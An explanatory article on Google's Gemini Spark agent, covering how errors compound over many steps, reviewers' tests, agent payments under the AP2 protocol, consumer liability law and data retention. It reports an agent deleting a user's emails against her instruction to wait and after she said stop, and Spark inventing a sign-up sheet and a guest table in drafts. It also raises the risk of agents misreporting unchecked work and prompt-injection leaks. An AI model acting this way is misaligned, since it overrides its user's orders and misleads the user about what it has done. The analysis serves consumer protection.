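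Suppose a parent schedules Spark to archive newsletters and unsubscribe from mailing lists every night, which is close to Google's first example of what Spark can do. Spark then mistakes the school's weekly bulletin for marketing. Archiving the bulletin does little harm, since the parent can still find it with a search. Unsubscribing is worse, because later bulletins never arrive and nothing in the inbox shows that they are missing. Spark might ask before unsubscribing if it has to submit a web form, but a parent who has approved 40 such requests may approve this one too.

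### Errors over many steps

If an agent completes each step of a task correctly with probability *p*, the chance that it gets all *n* steps right is *pⁿ*. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a 20-step task without error about 82% of the time, while one that is 95% reliable does so about 36% of the time.

Repeating a scheduled task has the same effect. If each run of a daily schedule has a 1% chance of including a bad action, the chance of at least one in 90 days is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Running the task weekly lowers that to about 12%, because there are only 13 runs. To have a 90% chance of completing 90 daily runs without a bad action, the agent would have to go wrong in only about one in 850 runs.

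These are illustrations, since Google has not published figures for Spark's reliability per step. They assume that every step is equally difficult, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

Correcting errors can make a large difference. If an agent that is 95% reliable per step notices and fixes half of its errors, its effective reliability rises to 97.5% per step, and its chance of finishing 20 steps correctly rises from 36% to about 60%. Many errors also don't matter. An agent that opens the wrong web page, goes back and opens the right one loses only a few seconds.

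Dependence between errors affects how they are spread across users, even when the average error rate is the same. For example, two agents might each take a bad action in 1% of daily runs on average. The first makes errors at random, while the second works perfectly for 99 users out of 100 but misreads the hundredth user's inbox every night. Over 90 days, about 60% of the first agent's users have at least one bad action, compared with 1% of the second's. Both agents average 0.9 bad actions per user, but with the second, each affected user gets 90.

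Real agents probably make both repeated and random errors. Repeated errors are easier to catch if the user looks at an early run, so it makes sense to check the first few runs of any new schedule closely. Catching random errors takes occasional checks for as long as the schedule exists.

Long tasks can also do worse than the formula suggests. An early error can spoil later steps that would otherwise have gone right. For example, if Spark picks the wrong week for a trip, it will then book a hotel for the wrong dates. Websites also change their layouts, and a schedule written in June may no longer suit the user in December.

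Running many tasks at once divides the user's attention. Fifteen tasks of 20 steps each make 300 steps, and if each step were 99% reliable, about three would go wrong. The user can read only one panel at a time, so they are unlikely to see all three errors as they happen.

### What reviewers found

In *Gemini's new AI agent is about as good as Google's demo*, Peters (2026) tested Spark for the technology site The Verge soon after launch, using jobs modelled on those Woodward had shown on stage. Google provided free access.

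Peters first asked Spark for an email to his wife with the family's average monthly grocery spending in 2026. He was astonished when Spark worked out who his wife was, found the budget spreadsheet even though "budget" wasn't in the file name, and drafted an email that used her first name and a sign-off the couple use only with each other.

However, Spark's average included May, which wasn't over yet, as Peters mentions in passing. A partial month pulls a monthly average down. If a family had spent $800 in each of the first four months and $600 so far in May, the average would be $760. The mistake is easy to miss because so much else in the email is right.

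A request for help with a block party went badly. Spark wrote an email that referred to a sign-up sheet that didn't exist, made up a table of who was bringing what, and produced an ugly slide deck with details of city permits. When Peters asked for the missing sheet, Spark created it and added the link to the draft.

The last request combined three jobs: monthly calendar reminders before his wife's birthday, an email to his family about a television episode, and a checklist for getting their toddler ready for preschool. He refused Spark access to his contacts, and it finished in about four minutes. The reminders were on the right days. The email linked to a trailer instead of the episode and left out his wife, and Spark couldn't share the checklist with her.

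None of these errors did damage, largely because Spark left the emails as drafts and Peters read them. He found himself "constantly watching it" or checking its notifications, and asked what good an assistant is if you have to micromanage it. His test was short and Spark was new to him, so he may have watched it more closely than a regular user would. But he was following Google's advice, and doing so took away much of the benefit that Google advertises.

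Singh (2026) had used the agent for longer when he wrote *Gemini Spark is almost a dream AI assistant*. He wanted to complain to Amazon about a defective mattress, which he expected to take at least 15 minutes. He gave Spark only the product's name, and it found the order in Gmail, tracked down a customer support address and drafted the complaint. Singh looked over the draft and pressed "Send".

On other jobs, Spark missed some defects when it checked its own work, and Singh had to compare the results with another Google app and go back and forth with the agent. He found that Perplexity Computer, a rival agent, checked its own work much more reliably. This affects the arithmetic above, because an agent that catches few of its own errors gains little from correcting them. Spark may be better at this now, since it was then running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google has since replaced in the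 free version.

TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome*, from August, is the most favourable of these reviews. The reviewer asked Spark to compare the price of a 65-inch television at four shops, plan a day out with two toddlers, and fill in a child's library card application. Spark put the television in the cart but stopped before paying, and it left the library form for the reviewer to approve. For the day out, it reserved a restaurant and prepared the museum tickets, but the review is unclear about whether it asked before reserving the restaurant.

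TechRadar's review reports no mistakes, and in its tests Spark paused where Google says it should. The review is weaker evidence on whether the work was right, because the writer doesn't mention checking the prices independently. All three reviewers also knew they were testing an agent and looked at its output. None of them measured what happens when a schedule runs for three months and its owner has stopped reading the results.

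### When an agent reports success

A user who hasn't watched a task has to rely largely on the agent's account of it, which can be wrong. For example, an agent asked to check 40 supplier websites for a price change might check ten and report that no prices had changed.

Peters saw a milder version of this when Spark drafted an email about a sign-up sheet it had never made. Users can protect themselves a little by asking for results that are quick to check, such as the price and a link for each of the 40 websites.

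Such checks can also go out of date, because Google can change Spark's model while a schedule is running. Spark launched on Gemini 3.5 Flash and was using Gemini 3.7 Flash by late August, and the free version had moved to Gemini 4 Hydrogen by November. A new model may be better overall and still make mistakes that the old one didn't, so a long-running schedule is worth checking again after a change.

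### The inbox that OpenClaw deleted

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had an accident with a comparable agent called OpenClaw, which is open source and runs on the user's own computer. By her account on X, she asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails anyway. It continued after she told it to stop from her phone, and she had to run to the Mac mini it was working on.

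Yue had used the same instruction for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. She attributed the failure to the size of her real inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, a process called *compaction*. Yue believed the summary had left out her instruction to wait.

This is a single case, and the explanation is her own. But it illustrates how an agent can become less safe as a long task goes on, which the simple formula leaves out. Her order to wait existed only as text in the conversation. If Google enforces Spark's confirmations in software outside the model, they should survive compaction, but a rule the user types into a task might not.

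Spark has some advantages over OpenClaw. It runs mainly in Google's cloud and the user can reach it from the mobile app, so stopping it shouldn't require getting to a particular computer. It also can't delete everything that OpenClaw can, though it can delete files in Drive. But Yue was awake and watching. If the same thing had happened at 3:00 in the morning, she probably wouldn't have found out until she woke up.

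### Small jobs first?

The cautious way to use Spark is to start with small jobs that are easy to reverse, and gradually give it larger ones if it handles those reliably. Early mistakes then do little harm, and the user learns what the agent gets wrong. Short tasks also have fewer steps at which the agent can fail.

But a good record on small jobs is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a daily schedule has run for 30 days without a mistake, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 9.5%, because an agent that made mistakes that often would have a 5% chance of going 30 days without one. Yue's weeks of success on a test inbox were little evidence of how the agent would handle a much larger one.

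Another objection is that Spark is less valuable for small jobs. Peters could have done everything he asked of Spark himself, only more slowly. Singh observes that there are only so many family holidays and birthday invitations to plan, and thinks Spark would be more useful in daily professional work. Mistakes there are also more likely to reach a client or cost someone money. If people must supervise every small job, they may save almost no time.

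Whether to leave the agent unwatched should probably depend more on how long the result takes to check and whether the user can reverse it than on the size of the task, which is the main question in both arguments. Singh's complaint to Amazon was a fairly substantial job that took a minute to read. The grocery average was a small job, but checking it properly meant opening the spreadsheet and redoing the sum. The school bulletin was a tiny part of a nightly tidy-up, and the user might not notice its loss for weeks.

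Users could divide large jobs by the kind of action instead of avoiding them. Spark could spend the night comparing hotels, reading reviews and drafting an itinerary, and the user could make the bookings in the morning. Spark would then do most of the work, while the user handled most of the irreversible steps. This would protect against many ordinary mistakes, but not against an attacker who makes Spark leak information, because Spark would still be reading private data and strangers' web pages overnight.

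Users can already tell Spark to draft and not send, though Yue's experience is a reason not to rely on an instruction alone. A setting that limited unattended runs to reading and drafting would be a stronger safeguard, because Google could enforce it outside the model. The October help page doesn't describe such a setting.

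## Letting the agent spend money

Google lets users set a limit on purchases before leaving the agent to work, which Newsroom America describes as a hard spending cap. The cap limits the cost of a mistake, but Spark can still buy the wrong thing within it. For such mistakes, Google relies on the user's approval and on the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a system of signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy.

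### From handing back the payment to making it

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and promised at its I/O conference in May 2026 that the protocol would limit what agents could spend. Spark's first release in Chrome was more cautious. In July, Coimbra and Dsilva wrote that Spark would involve users in payments "by handing the task back to you".

Since 17 November, Spark has been able to pay through Google Pay. Before buying a USB-C charger for Woodward, it asked him about wattage and colour. It also found a discount code that saved $10. According to Steele, Gemini requires human approval before giving out payment information.

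Google works with American Express, Mastercard and Visa to secure these purchases with *tokens*, numbers that stand in for the real card number. Users keep their card's points and purchase protections, and the receipts go to Google Wallet.

It is unclear what the cap counts. If a user sets it at $100 and has the maximum of 15 tasks running, the possible totals are very different:

| If the cap applies to | Spark could spend |
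|---|---|
| Each purchase | Any amount, in purchases of up to $100 |
| Each task | $1,500 |
| Each month | $100 a month |

On 25 November, Google's help index listed a page called "Make purchases & payments with Gemini Apps". Users can check it for the answer before relying on the cap.

An older Google Pay feature, agentic checkout, has a clearer limit. The user confirms a total price, and Google promises on its June help page that the purchase won't go through if the price rises above that total. Spark may not follow the same rules. In June, agentic checkout didn't accept discount codes, but Spark used one for Woodward's charger.

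### How AP2 works

Newsroom America and Rijo both report that Spark's purchases use AP2. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes AP2 version 0.2, assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", so it treats the agent itself as a possible attacker. It requires ordinary software, not a language model, to make the checks.

The protocol depends on *digital signatures*, which are codes computed from a document with a secret key. Other people can check who signed, and any later change to the document invalidates the signature. A *mandate* is a signed record of what the user has authorised. Each purchase needs a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money.

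If the user is present, a purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs it. The signature commits the shop to those goods at that price.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates for that cart.
3. A screen that no AI model controls shows them to the user. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates.
4. The company that holds the card details, such as a digital wallet provider, checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
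5. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the cart and charges the token. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

AP2 lets the signature in step 3 come from either the user's own key or, once the user has approved, a key belonging to the company behind the agent. If Spark works the second way, the "user's signature" is Google's claim that the user agreed. A bank could verify that Google had signed, but it would have to trust Google that the user had approved.

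To buy something while the user is away, the agent needs an *open* mandate, which lists conditions instead of a finished cart. The agent must first state its interpretation of the request, and the user confirms it and approves the conditions. When the agent later finds a cart that meets the conditions, it signs a *closed* mandate for that cart with its own key. The other parties receive both mandates and check the cart against the conditions. A shop that isn't sure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm.

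| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | The goods, the price and any terms the shop includes | The amount, the shop and the card |
| Who receives it | The shop | The wallet provider, the shop's payment processor and, where needed, the card network |
| Conditions the user can set in advance | Acceptable items, quantities and shops | Highest amount, total budget, shops, cards and dates |

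In the payment mandate, the card network sees only a code computed from the signed cart, not the items the user bought. The code allows someone to match the payment mandate to the cart later.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can together prove what the shop offered, what the user or Google signed, and what the agent accepted, but not that the user understood the request or that the parcel arrived. AP2 leaves others to decide how disputes work and how long anyone must keep the records.

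The bank may not have the records anyway. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, October 2026) reported that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for them to get that information.

### Running shoes for under $120

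A user asks Spark to "buy running shoes in my size for under $120 when they go on sale". She wears a women's 9, and the pair she likes normally costs $150.

The request is too vague for an open mandate. *Agents of Commerce*, which calls this kind of document an "intent mandate", describes an agent asking a buyer of running shoes to settle the top price, size and colour. In AP2's current version, the conditions might be:

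- one pair, with the product code for that model in a women's 9
- from either of two named shops
- a payment of at most $119.99, on one particular card
- valid for 30 days

In AP2's sample, a mandate for a pair of sneakers expires after an hour. The designers recommend the shortest period that lets the agent finish the job, because a misled agent then has less time to misuse the mandate. An agent that has to wait for a sale needs a longer mandate.

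Two weeks later, one of the shops cuts the price to $104. With 8% sales tax ($8.32) and $5 for shipping, the total is $117.32. The shop signs the cart and the agent signs the closed mandates. The wallet provider checks the amount, the card and the shop. The shop checks that the shoes are on the user's list. If she has also set Google's cap at $120, the total is within that limit too.

AP2's limit applies to the whole payment. If the shop had cut the price only to $112, the total would have been $125.96, and the wallet provider should have refused the payment. Some users would call that refusal a mistake, since the shoes would have cost less than $120.

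It is also unclear whether her approval two weeks earlier would count as the human approval that Steele describes, or whether Google would require Spark to ask again before paying for the finished cart.

The shoes pinch, so she returns them. In *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* (version of 25 November), which covers purchases made in a Gemini chat, Google tells buyers to contact the shop about returns. Deleting an order from Google's order list doesn't cancel it. IT Brief Australia reports that when a shopper pays through Google Pay, the retailer remains the merchant of record, the business that formally makes the sale. If the shop refunds the shoes and the tax but not the shipping, she gets $112.32 back and loses $5, plus any return postage.

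A refund may not restore the user's budget. When a mandate allows repeated purchases, AP2's total-budget rule adds each approved amount to a running total but has no step for subtracting refunds.

### Four ways it could go wrong

Small changes to the story show which mistakes each safeguard can catch.

| What goes wrong | Spending cap | Mandate | Confirmation before paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong size | Doesn't help | Catches it if the conditions list only the right size | Catches it if the request shows the size |
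| Non-refundable sale | Doesn't help | Has no standard condition for this | Catches it if the request shows the return terms |
| Two orders, each under $120 | Catches it only if the cap covers both together | Forbids the second order, but may not block it | The user may notice the second request |
| Fraudulent shop | Limits the loss | Catches it if the user named only honest shops | Depends on whether the user spots the fraud |

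If the agent orders the wrong size, the spending cap won't catch it, because a women's 8 costs the same as a 9. The mandate will catch it if the agent knows her size but picks the wrong box at the checkout, because the product code won't match. But Spark might have taken the size from an old email receipt for shoes she bought for her daughter. The mandate would then list the wrong size, and every later check would confirm that the agent was buying what she had approved.

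**Non-refundable sale.** Shops often refuse returns on sale items, so a user who waits for a discount may be unable to return what the agent buys. AP2's sample cart includes the shop's return policy, which the user could read if she were present; otherwise, the agent would accept the shop's terms for her. AP2 version 0.2 has no condition requiring shops to accept returns, but developers could add one. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a separate standard that records such terms before a purchase and stops riskier choices until a person approves.

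**If the agent orders twice**, two pairs at $117.32 each come to $234.64. Under AP2, an agent may not reuse an open mandate unless it has a signed receipt rejecting its first attempt. That should prevent duplicates caused by retrying too soon. But the rule binds mainly the agent, which is the part AP2's designers trust least. Wallet providers, networks and payment processors may refuse a second use, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A stricter mandate could allow only one purchase and a total budget of $120, which the wallet provider would then have to check. None of this helps if the user forgets her first request and sets up a second task, because she would then have approved two valid mandates.

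If criminals run the shop, its check that the goods match the user's list is worthless. The wallet provider separately refuses any shop that isn't on a list of approved shops, but only if the user required such a list and the agent didn't add the fraudulent shop to it. If the payment goes through, the user loses at most $119.99, and the token should be useless for other purchases. This is safer than typing a card number into a fake website, whose owners may use the number for more payments.

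### Who pays for the wrong shoes

US law limits what cardholders owe for unauthorised charges, and it lets credit card users dispute charges for goods that never arrive or aren't what they ordered. Both sets of rules are much older than AI agents, so it is uncertain how courts will apply them to Spark.

Under Regulation Z, the federal rule on credit cards, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. But a charge is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Someone who told Spark to buy running shoes and received a pair one size too small will struggle to show that the charge was unauthorised.

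The rule for debit cards, Regulation E, looks even less favourable. Under its official commentary, a consumer who gives a card to a family member or co-worker is fully liable if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. A court might treat an AI agent as the user's own tool rather than as a co-worker, but a purchase made with one's own tool is also hard to call unauthorised.

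The user has a better case if an attacker took control of the agent through planted instructions, since she never gave the attacker any authority. She would still have to persuade the bank that this had happened, even though the payment might carry a valid signature.

Credit card users can also dispute a charge as a billing error if the goods never arrived or weren't delivered as agreed. They generally have to do so in writing within 60 days of the statement. Applied to the shoes, the rules probably come out like this:

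- If Spark ordered the wrong size, the shop delivered what the order said. The user has to rely on the shop's return policy.
- If Spark ordered a 9 and the shop sent an 8, she can dispute the charge, and the signed cart is excellent evidence for her.
- If the sale was non-refundable, she probably bears the whole $117.32. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software agents can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms.
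- If Spark ordered two pairs, a mandate for one pair supports her claim that she never authorised the second. Returning it may be quicker.
- If the shop was fraudulent and sent nothing, the card issuer should refund her.

Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right to dispute a charge for goods that don't arrive, so they depend more on the policies of their bank and card network. This alone makes a credit card the safer choice for an agent's purchases.

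The law doesn't clearly make Google pay for Spark's mistakes, and Google's page on auto browse puts the responsibility on users.

### Proof for the user or against her

Google Cloud argues for AP2 with the example of an agent that buys concert tickets. Without signed limits, the user would have to trust the agent with a credit card and hope that it didn't buy 200 tickets. The argument is sound, because a card number gives whoever holds it access to the card's whole credit limit. A mandate for one pair of shoes allows at most $119.99 of spending, and companies other than the agent's maker can refuse anything above that, so the protection doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

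One objection to keeping a record of what the user authorised is that it can also help a bank or shop blame her for the agent's choices. PYMNTS observes that someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, not every choice the agent makes. But a signed mandate with a $3,000 limit could make it look as though she had approved any booking under that amount.

AP2 leaves liability rules to the card networks, and its designers want to give the networks evidence on which to base them. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, however, an earlier version included an illustrative liability table that separated wrong picks the user had approved from those she hadn't. If the networks adopt that distinction, who bears the loss could depend on a single click. In Anthropic's experiment, most people clicked yes to an obviously dangerous command, so a click is poor evidence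 that the user noticed a mistake such as the wrong shoe size.

The records can also help the user. If Spark paid $180 under a mandate for $119.99, she could prove that it had exceeded her limit, whereas someone who had handed over a card number would have only their own account of what they had asked for. How much the records help depends largely on how narrow the mandate is. A mandate that names the shoe, the size and the shop makes many mistakes easier to block and to prove, while one that says only "under $120" allows almost any purchase below that price.

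The mandate also leaves out some of the best evidence of what she wanted. It contains the agent's version of her request, and AP2 is designed to keep her conversation with the agent private from the shop and the network. The bank would see an approved order for a women's 8. The words "in my size" would be in Spark's task thread. Google could check them there and refund her for its agent's mistake, if it chose to offer such a guarantee.

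## What happens to the user's data

Spark creates many records, including the task thread that could show what a shopper asked for. It is easy to confuse what Spark reads, what Google keeps, what Google uses the data for, and what reaches other companies. A user might let Spark read a hospital letter to put the appointment in their calendar, but not want Google to store a summary of the letter for 18 months, train a model on it, or pass it to another company.

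Most of the rules are in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which in late October consisted of a notice dated 13 October and answers to privacy questions dated 26 October. Google changed some of the rules in mid-November.

### What Spark reads

Besides connected apps, browsers and linked folders, Spark can use the user's past chats, location and Personal Intelligence. Google introduced Personal Intelligence in January 2026. It lets Gemini reason across Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube history without the user telling it where to look (Roth, 2026, *Google's AI future demands trust — and your personal data*, The Verge). A request to plan a weekend away could therefore draw on holiday photos and old searches that the user never mentioned.

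Google always collects some location data. By default, this is a general area based on the user's IP address or the home and work addresses in their account. With permission, Gemini also uses the device's precise location. Before storing a location with the user's activity, Google blurs it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. This offers little privacy if the text of a task already contains a specific address, such as that of the user's hotel.

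Google has said that Gemini does not read emails "indiscriminately". This commits Google to some kind of selection, so Spark shouldn't open a medical letter while looking for a flight confirmation. But the statement doesn't limit how much Spark reads. A weekly recap of the inbox requires all of that week's mail, and a search for forgotten subscriptions could involve years of receipts. The statement also doesn't specify what Google may do with an email after Spark has opened it for a good reason.

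Users can only partly check the promise. The work panel lists the files Spark has read, but the October help page doesn't describe a similar list of emails.

### What Google keeps

Google's retention periods differ by type of data:

| Data | How long Google keeps it | Whether deleting Gemini activity removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chats and task threads | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Yes, except for chats that human reviewers have seen |
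| Chats seen by human reviewers | Up to three years | No |
| Instructions the user has saved for Gemini | Until the user deletes them | The user manages them separately |
| Remote browser and remote computer data | Until the user deletes it, though Google sometimes deletes browser data sooner | The user manages it separately |
| How often the user uses Gemini | Until the user deletes their Google account | No |

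Google also keeps some data for longer for security, fraud prevention and financial records.

The default period of 18 months is long for an agent that works on a schedule. If Spark sorts a user's mail every night, the stored activity covers about 550 runs. The record of each run may contain only a few lines about a few emails, but together the records give a fairly detailed account of the user's correspondence.

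Until November, a setting called Keep Activity controlled both whether Google saved chats and whether it trained on them. With the setting off, Google kept new chats for 72 hours. Users couldn't use Spark with the setting off, because its remote browser and remote computer required it, and turning it off also disconnected Workspace.

Google has since replaced that setting with separate ones for history and training. Dellinger (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months*, that Google will keep chats conducted with history off for about two months, roughly 20 times as long as before. OpenAI and Anthropic state a retention period of 30 days for their nearest equivalents, though both may keep some chats longer. Google says it keeps these chats to respond to the user, process feedback and protect Google, its users and the public, but it declined to tell Dellinger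 why this now requires two months.

The longer period mainly affects people who chat with Gemini with history turned off. Spark users presumably still need history on, so their task threads are kept for the default 18 months unless the user chooses a shorter period.

### What Google uses it for

Google uses Gemini data to provide and personalise the service, protect against abuse, improve its products and train generative AI models. Spark's users couldn't opt out of training until November, so the separate training control is an improvement. It should let people use Spark without Google training future models on their tasks.

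Reports conflict on the new controls' default settings. McNeal (2026) wrote in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* that both history and training are off by default. Сизов (2026) wrote in *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* that this is true only for people who had already turned off Keep Activity, and that history stays on for everyone else. Сизов's version fits better with the old default, since Keep Activity was on for adults with personal accounts (anoni.net community, *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats*, 2026). Neither report makes clear whether training starts on or off for people who had left Keep Activity on, but they can check on the History page in Gemini's settings.

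Training can involve material from the mailbox. On its page about personalisation with Connected Apps, Google lists training generative AI models among the uses of data from those apps. Google could use this data without training on whole inboxes, because a task thread can contain parts of an email. If Spark summarises a hospital letter, for example, the summary is in the thread, and Google could train on it.

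Human reviewers also read a "subset" of chats, but Google doesn't say what percentage. They judge whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate, poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside service providers. But it doesn't promise to remove names from the text, and the anoni.net community infers that they stay in. An agent's chats probably contain many names, since Spark needs a person's name and address to email them a lease, for example.

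Turning off training won't stop all human review. Google reserves the right to use chats for safety, with reviewers' help, whatever the user's settings. The settings also don't control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Under the October rules, a user who sent feedback with Keep Activity off also gave Google the last 24 hours of their chats, including any content from connected apps. If the new training control has the same exception for feedback, someone who reports that Spark mishandled a medical email may be sending that email to a reviewer.

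Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users clearly if this changes. But in the launch-day version of its notice, dated 19 May, Google said that cart and order data from shopping in Gemini goes to Google Wallet, and that Google may use it for ads, depending on the user's settings. It said the same of Google Pay transactions made in Gemini. Buying something through Spark might therefore affect the ads a person sees.

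### What other companies receive

Google says it doesn't sell users' personal information, but Spark often has to share it to complete a task. For example, a hotel needs a guest's name and a shop needs an address. Under the October notice, Gemini shares "necessary" information with other services and third parties. This can include sensitive information from connected apps, linked folders and files on the remote computer.

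Google doesn't define "necessary", and Spark initially decides what qualifies. Google warns in its notice that Gemini can make mistakes, such as unexpectedly sharing data with third parties. The company that receives the data then handles it under its own policy. Deleting the task later removes Google's record but not the company's copy. For custom apps that users add through MCP, Google says it does not control, monitor or secure the servers that receive the data.

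The settings that affect each stage are in different places, and each has limits:

| Stage | What the user can change | What this doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Connected apps, Personal Intelligence, linked folders, precise location | Google still collects a general location |
| Keeping | Auto-delete period; deletion of activity; deletion of remote data | Chats that reviewers have already seen |
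| Using | The training control; ad settings in Wallet and Google Pay | Safety reviews and anonymised data |
| Sharing | Disconnecting an app; refusing a request for approval | Copies that other companies already hold |

### Work and school accounts

Business customers get stronger promises about training. According to the anoni.net community's reading of Google's terms, Google doesn't train its models on data from qualifying Workspace editions, or have reviewers read chats and uploaded files from the Gemini app, without the customer's permission.

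The "customer" is the organisation, not the employee. Google says that an administrator controls the activity settings on work and school accounts, and that users may be unable to change or even see how long their chats are kept. An employee who asks an agent on a work account to move a hospital appointment is therefore better protected than a home user against Google training on the request, but has less say over the record, which the employer controls.

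### The restaurant and the antidepressant

Most of these settings base privacy on who may have which data. *Contextual integrity*, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, starts from the circumstances in which someone shared the data. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) summarizes her idea that privacy is about appropriate flows of information, not secrecy. For example, a doctor whose patient mentions a drinking problem may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer.

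The theory describes a flow of information by five features: the kind of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the condition under which the sender shares it. Changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow wrong.

Suppose a user asks Spark to book dinner and "mention my dietary needs". Spark finds a hospital letter in Gmail about the user's antidepressant, an older type that can react dangerously with aged cheese and cured meat. Spark then writes in the notes box on the restaurant's website that the guest can't have these foods because of the antidepressant.

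| | The hospital's letter | Spark's note |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The drug and the foods to avoid | The same |
| Person it is about | The user | The user |
| Sender | The hospital | Spark, on the user's behalf |
| Recipient | The user | The restaurant, and perhaps its booking service |
| Condition | Medical confidentiality | Getting a suitable meal |

The kitchen needs the list of foods but not the name of the drug, so the note should have left out the drug. No attacker was involved, and the user had connected Gmail and asked Spark to mention their diet. Blocking all medical information would also be wrong, because the list of foods comes from the same letter and leaving it out could put the user in hospital.

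Sometimes the note should include even the reason for a request. Kitchen staff who know the user has coeliac disease are more likely to keep the food away from flour than staff who think "no gluten" is a preference. An agent has to work out what the recipient will do with each detail, which is harder than recognising that a document is medical.

Under Google's safeguards, Spark should ask before submitting the form, which gives the user a chance to catch the mistake. The user could then delete the reason if the request shows the full note. Google describes a more precise check for phone calls made from eligible Pixel phones, where Gemini confirms the information it plans to share before it dials. The same confirmation would be useful before every web form is submitted.

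Research on older models suggests that an agent can identify information as private and still leak it. Mireshghallah (2025) reported in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* that GPT-4 leaked confidential information 22% of the time in scenarios involving several parties, compared with 95% for GPT-3.5. In half of GPT-4's leaks, the model had explicitly identified the information as private. Leaks also became more common over long interactions when models could use a persistent store of data, rising from 0% to 20% over 50 queries. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so these rates are weak evidence of how often Spark leaks data today. But Spark often has long interactions with persistent data too, because it works with the same mailbox for months.

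Google researchers Eugene Bagdasarian and Marco Gruteser wrote for Google Research in October that agents must understand norms of this kind and be constrained by them. They introduced a workshop report, inspired by contextual integrity, that sorts the open problems into system, model and user problems. The antidepressant example involves all three. The model has to identify the drug's name as something the kitchen doesn't need. The system should be able to withhold the name if the model includes it anyway. The user needs a way to express a preference about medical details without writing a rule for every restaurant.

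Researchers also disagree about how well the theory fits agents, and whether to revise, supplement or replace it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one instruction can become actions in several services at once, so the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance. The theory gives a clear answer in the restaurant example because people have long told waiters what they can't eat, but no comparable custom covers what an agent may tell another company's agent.

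### The other people in the inbox

Suppose a friend emails the user about her divorce, and the user later asks Spark to summarise the week's mail. The friend never agreed to Google's terms for Gemini and probably doesn't know that the user has an agent.

In the part of its notice on European and British law, Google says it processes personal data that users give Gemini about other people to answer requests, such as summarising an email from a named contact. It cites *legitimate interests* as its legal ground, which under those laws can justify processing without the person's consent if their own interests don't outweigh Google's. Privacy law may also give the contact a right to object, but they would have to know about the processing first.

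One could argue that Spark changes nothing important. The user could always read her email, search it or show it to a human secretary, and mail providers have long scanned messages for spam. If Spark is just a tool for reading her own mail, its summary of an email stays between her and the sender.

This is a good defence of the summary, but not of every later use of her email. She told her friend about her divorce so that he would support her. If part of that email ends up in a task thread that Google uses for training or sends to a reviewer, such as a contractor grading the AI's summary, it reaches a new recipient for a different purpose.

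Only the user can turn off training or shorten the retention period, so people who write to the user can't do either for their own messages. The new training control therefore protects them as well as the user. A user who doesn't mind Google training on their own requests might still have reason to turn training off for their friends' sake.

### One company with the whole picture

Roth raised a broader concern just after Google announced Spark. Other AI companies let people connect outside apps, she wrote, but Google already stores much of the data Gemini can use, and access to it "lies behind a simple opt-in menu". She saw this as one of Google's main advantages in the AI race, and Spark as reaching further into people's information. She thought the remaining questions were whether people trust the companies enough and what they consider too private.

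Google has had users' emails, photos and searches for years, but combining them can reveal more than each does alone. A pharmacy receipt in Gmail, a search about morning sickness and a blank hour in the calendar spent near a clinic might each mean little. An agent that reads all three could infer a pregnancy that the user hasn't told anyone about. Spark also reaches material that Google may never have held, such as files on a Mac, accounts on other companies' websites, and data from connected outside services.

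Google stresses that connecting these sources is optional and that users can disconnect them. Roth agrees that it is "completely optional". Eligible users can also ask Gemini "What do you know about me?" to see its summary of them, then correct or delete parts of it more easily than most companies that build profiles of people allow. At I/O, Woodward said that millions of people used Personal Intelligence every day, for tasks ranging from getting trip recommendations to thinking through a career change.

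The choice protects people who decline, but it is less useful to someone who wants the agent without the profile, because much of Spark's value comes from combining sources. Opting out later also doesn't fully undo having opted in. Google says Gemini's answers may take days to reflect that a user has deleted an email from Gmail. For most people, connecting less from the start, for example by leaving Personal Intelligence off, is a more realistic protection.

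*Thele v. Google*, filed in federal court in California in November 2025, also concerns consent. It is a proposed class action, a suit one person brings for a larger group that a court must approve before the case can proceed on the group's behalf. Thomas Thele alleged that Google had turned on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet the month before without users' knowledge, after previously letting them choose whether to use it. He sued under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against secretly recording confidential communications.

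These are allegations about Gemini's features inside Gmail, six months before Spark existed. They still bear on Google's defence that Spark's connections are optional, because users who have to turn a connection on have agreed to it, whereas one that is on by default may be active without their knowledge.

### Why Spark is missing from Europe

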